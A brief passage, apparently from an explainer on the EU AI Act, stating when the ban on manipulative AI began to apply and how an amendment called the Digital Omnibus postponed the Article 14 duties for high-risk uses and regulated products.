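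The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties in Article 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
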